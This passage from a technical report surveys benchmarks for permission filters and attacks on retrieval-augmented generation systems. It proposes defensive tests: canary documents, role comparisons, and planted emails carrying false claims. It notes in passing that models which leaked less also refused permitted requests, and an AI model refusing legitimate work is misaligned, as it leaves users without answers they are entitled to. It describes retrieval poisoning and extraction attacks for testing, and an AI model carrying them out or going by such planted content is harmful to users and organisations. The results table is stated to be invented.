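Two of the permission benchmarks involve no document ranking. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tests models that turn questions into database queries and must respect the user's role, and it leaves document retrieval for future work. Models that leaked less tended to refuse permitted requests too. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes a test in which a model grants or denies requests according to the user's job. Either benchmark could help someone who wants a language model to judge access, but a company whose database applies the filter needs a different test.

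The benchmarks for attacks and unsafe answers are also of limited use for judging a permission filter. Kumar and Sahaym list one called RSB, which runs 13 poisoning attacks against seven defences. It reports false-positive rates, but its planted texts contain the exact target question, so a filter may do better on it than against a careful attacker. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers questions designed to make a system retrieve sensitive text and repeat it word for word.

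*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tested models under four conditions. In one, the documents were on topic but didn't contain the unsafe answer, and in another they were random and safe. This design isolates the effect of the documents on the model, but it leaves out the search step, so a good result doesn't show which documents a company's own system would retrieve.

Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe prompt assembly as an underexplored weak point. A benchmark that supplies a ready-made set of documents can't detect displacement, one of the risks at this step.

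*MemArena* comes closest to a joint test because it scores permissions and usefulness together. It defines P as the share of forbidden questions whose answers don't reveal the secret and U as the share of 71 permitted questions answered correctly, then combines them in an F1 score, 2PU / (P + U).

The score improves on counting leaks alone because a system that never answers gets zero, despite its perfect privacy. Suppose a system ignores permissions, finds any fact with probability r and reveals whatever it finds. Then P is 1 − r and U is r, so the score is 2r(1 − r), which is at most 0.5. A score well above 0.5 suggests that the system treats permitted and forbidden questions differently, if both kinds are equally hard to answer.

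None of the 25 set-ups in *MemArena* applied the permission. When a set-up didn't reveal a secret, it was because the secret wasn't available to it. But the prompt didn't identify which facts were private, so the models had to guess. A system with an ordinary permission filter would have an easier task.

### A test that a company could run

A company can fill many of these gaps by testing its own system with its own labels. To decide what to cover, it could start with the 2025 list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. The list has an entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, which provides guidance but no score.

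The simplest check is to ask the same question under two roles. In the invoice example, an administrator who may read everything should get the email, the memo and the policy, while the buyer should get the exception instead of the memo. If the memo appears in the buyer's results, the filter has leaked. If the exception is missing, the filter may have run out of candidates, or the index may have lost the path to it.

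The company can also compare the buyer's results with those from a copy of the index that contains only what the buyer may read. The two lists should nearly match. Small differences in ranking don't necessarily indicate a leak, because BM25 usually calculates how rare each word is across the whole collection, including documents the buyer can't open.

#### Canary documents

A canary document is a fake confidential file containing a fact that exists nowhere else, such as a settlement of €41,873 with an invented supplier. The tester asks about it from an account that shouldn't have access, then looks for the number in the search results, the prompt, the answer and the citations. A specific number works better than a distinctive sentence because the model usually keeps the number when it rewrites the text. The tester should also ask follow-up questions, since one question wasn't enough to reveal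 the copying guard's weakness.

Canaries should enter the index by the normal upload route, so that they get their labels the same way real files do. Each should cover a different subject, so that 300 canaries come reasonably close to 300 independent probes. The tester should first run the same questions on an isolated copy with the permission filter switched off. The following results are invented.

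| System | Canaries found, filter off (of 300) | Canaries found, filter on | Upper bound for findable canaries | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 290 | 0 | 1% | 84% |
| B | 60 | 0 | 5% | 51% |

Both systems have a measured leakage rate of zero, but system B's search is so poor that only 60 probes tested its filter. The last column should cover each role separately, because an average may hide a filter that works well for managers but returns almost nothing to contractors.

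A second set of canaries can test integrity. An outside account sends emails with harmless false claims, such as the wrong opening time for the canteen, and the tester counts how often these emails enter the prompt and change the answer. Only some of the emails should repeat the question a user is likely to ask, because a filter that looks for that question will miss the rest.

#### Permission changes and chunk sizes

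To test permission changes, the tester removes an account from the finance group and keeps asking about a finance canary from that account until the canary stops appearing. Some questions should continue an old conversation or match an earlier question closely enough to trigger a saved answer. The tester should report the longest delay between the account's removal and the canary's last appearance. The tester should also remove the label from one canary and check that no ordinary account can retrieve it.

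The company should then rebuild the index with several chunk sizes and repeat the tests. If it always retrieves five chunks, it will compare 1,000 tokens of text at the smallest size with 4,000 at the largest, and the larger chunks may leak more only because they contain more text. Retrieving 20 chunks of 200 tokens, ten of 400 or five of 800 keeps the total at 4,000. After each rebuild, a program can list every chunk that contains a canary's number and check its label. This finds copies that lost their label at a chunk boundary, even if no test question retrieves them.

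Canaries test how the system treats new files, but they can't find an old file that someone shared too widely years ago. Random checks are unlikely to find it either. If five of 10,000 files have dangerously wrong permissions, a random sample of 300 has only a 14% chance of including any of them. A tester can do better by signing in as an ordinary employee and asking about salaries, planned redundancies and mergers, because the search will rank the exposed files near the top.
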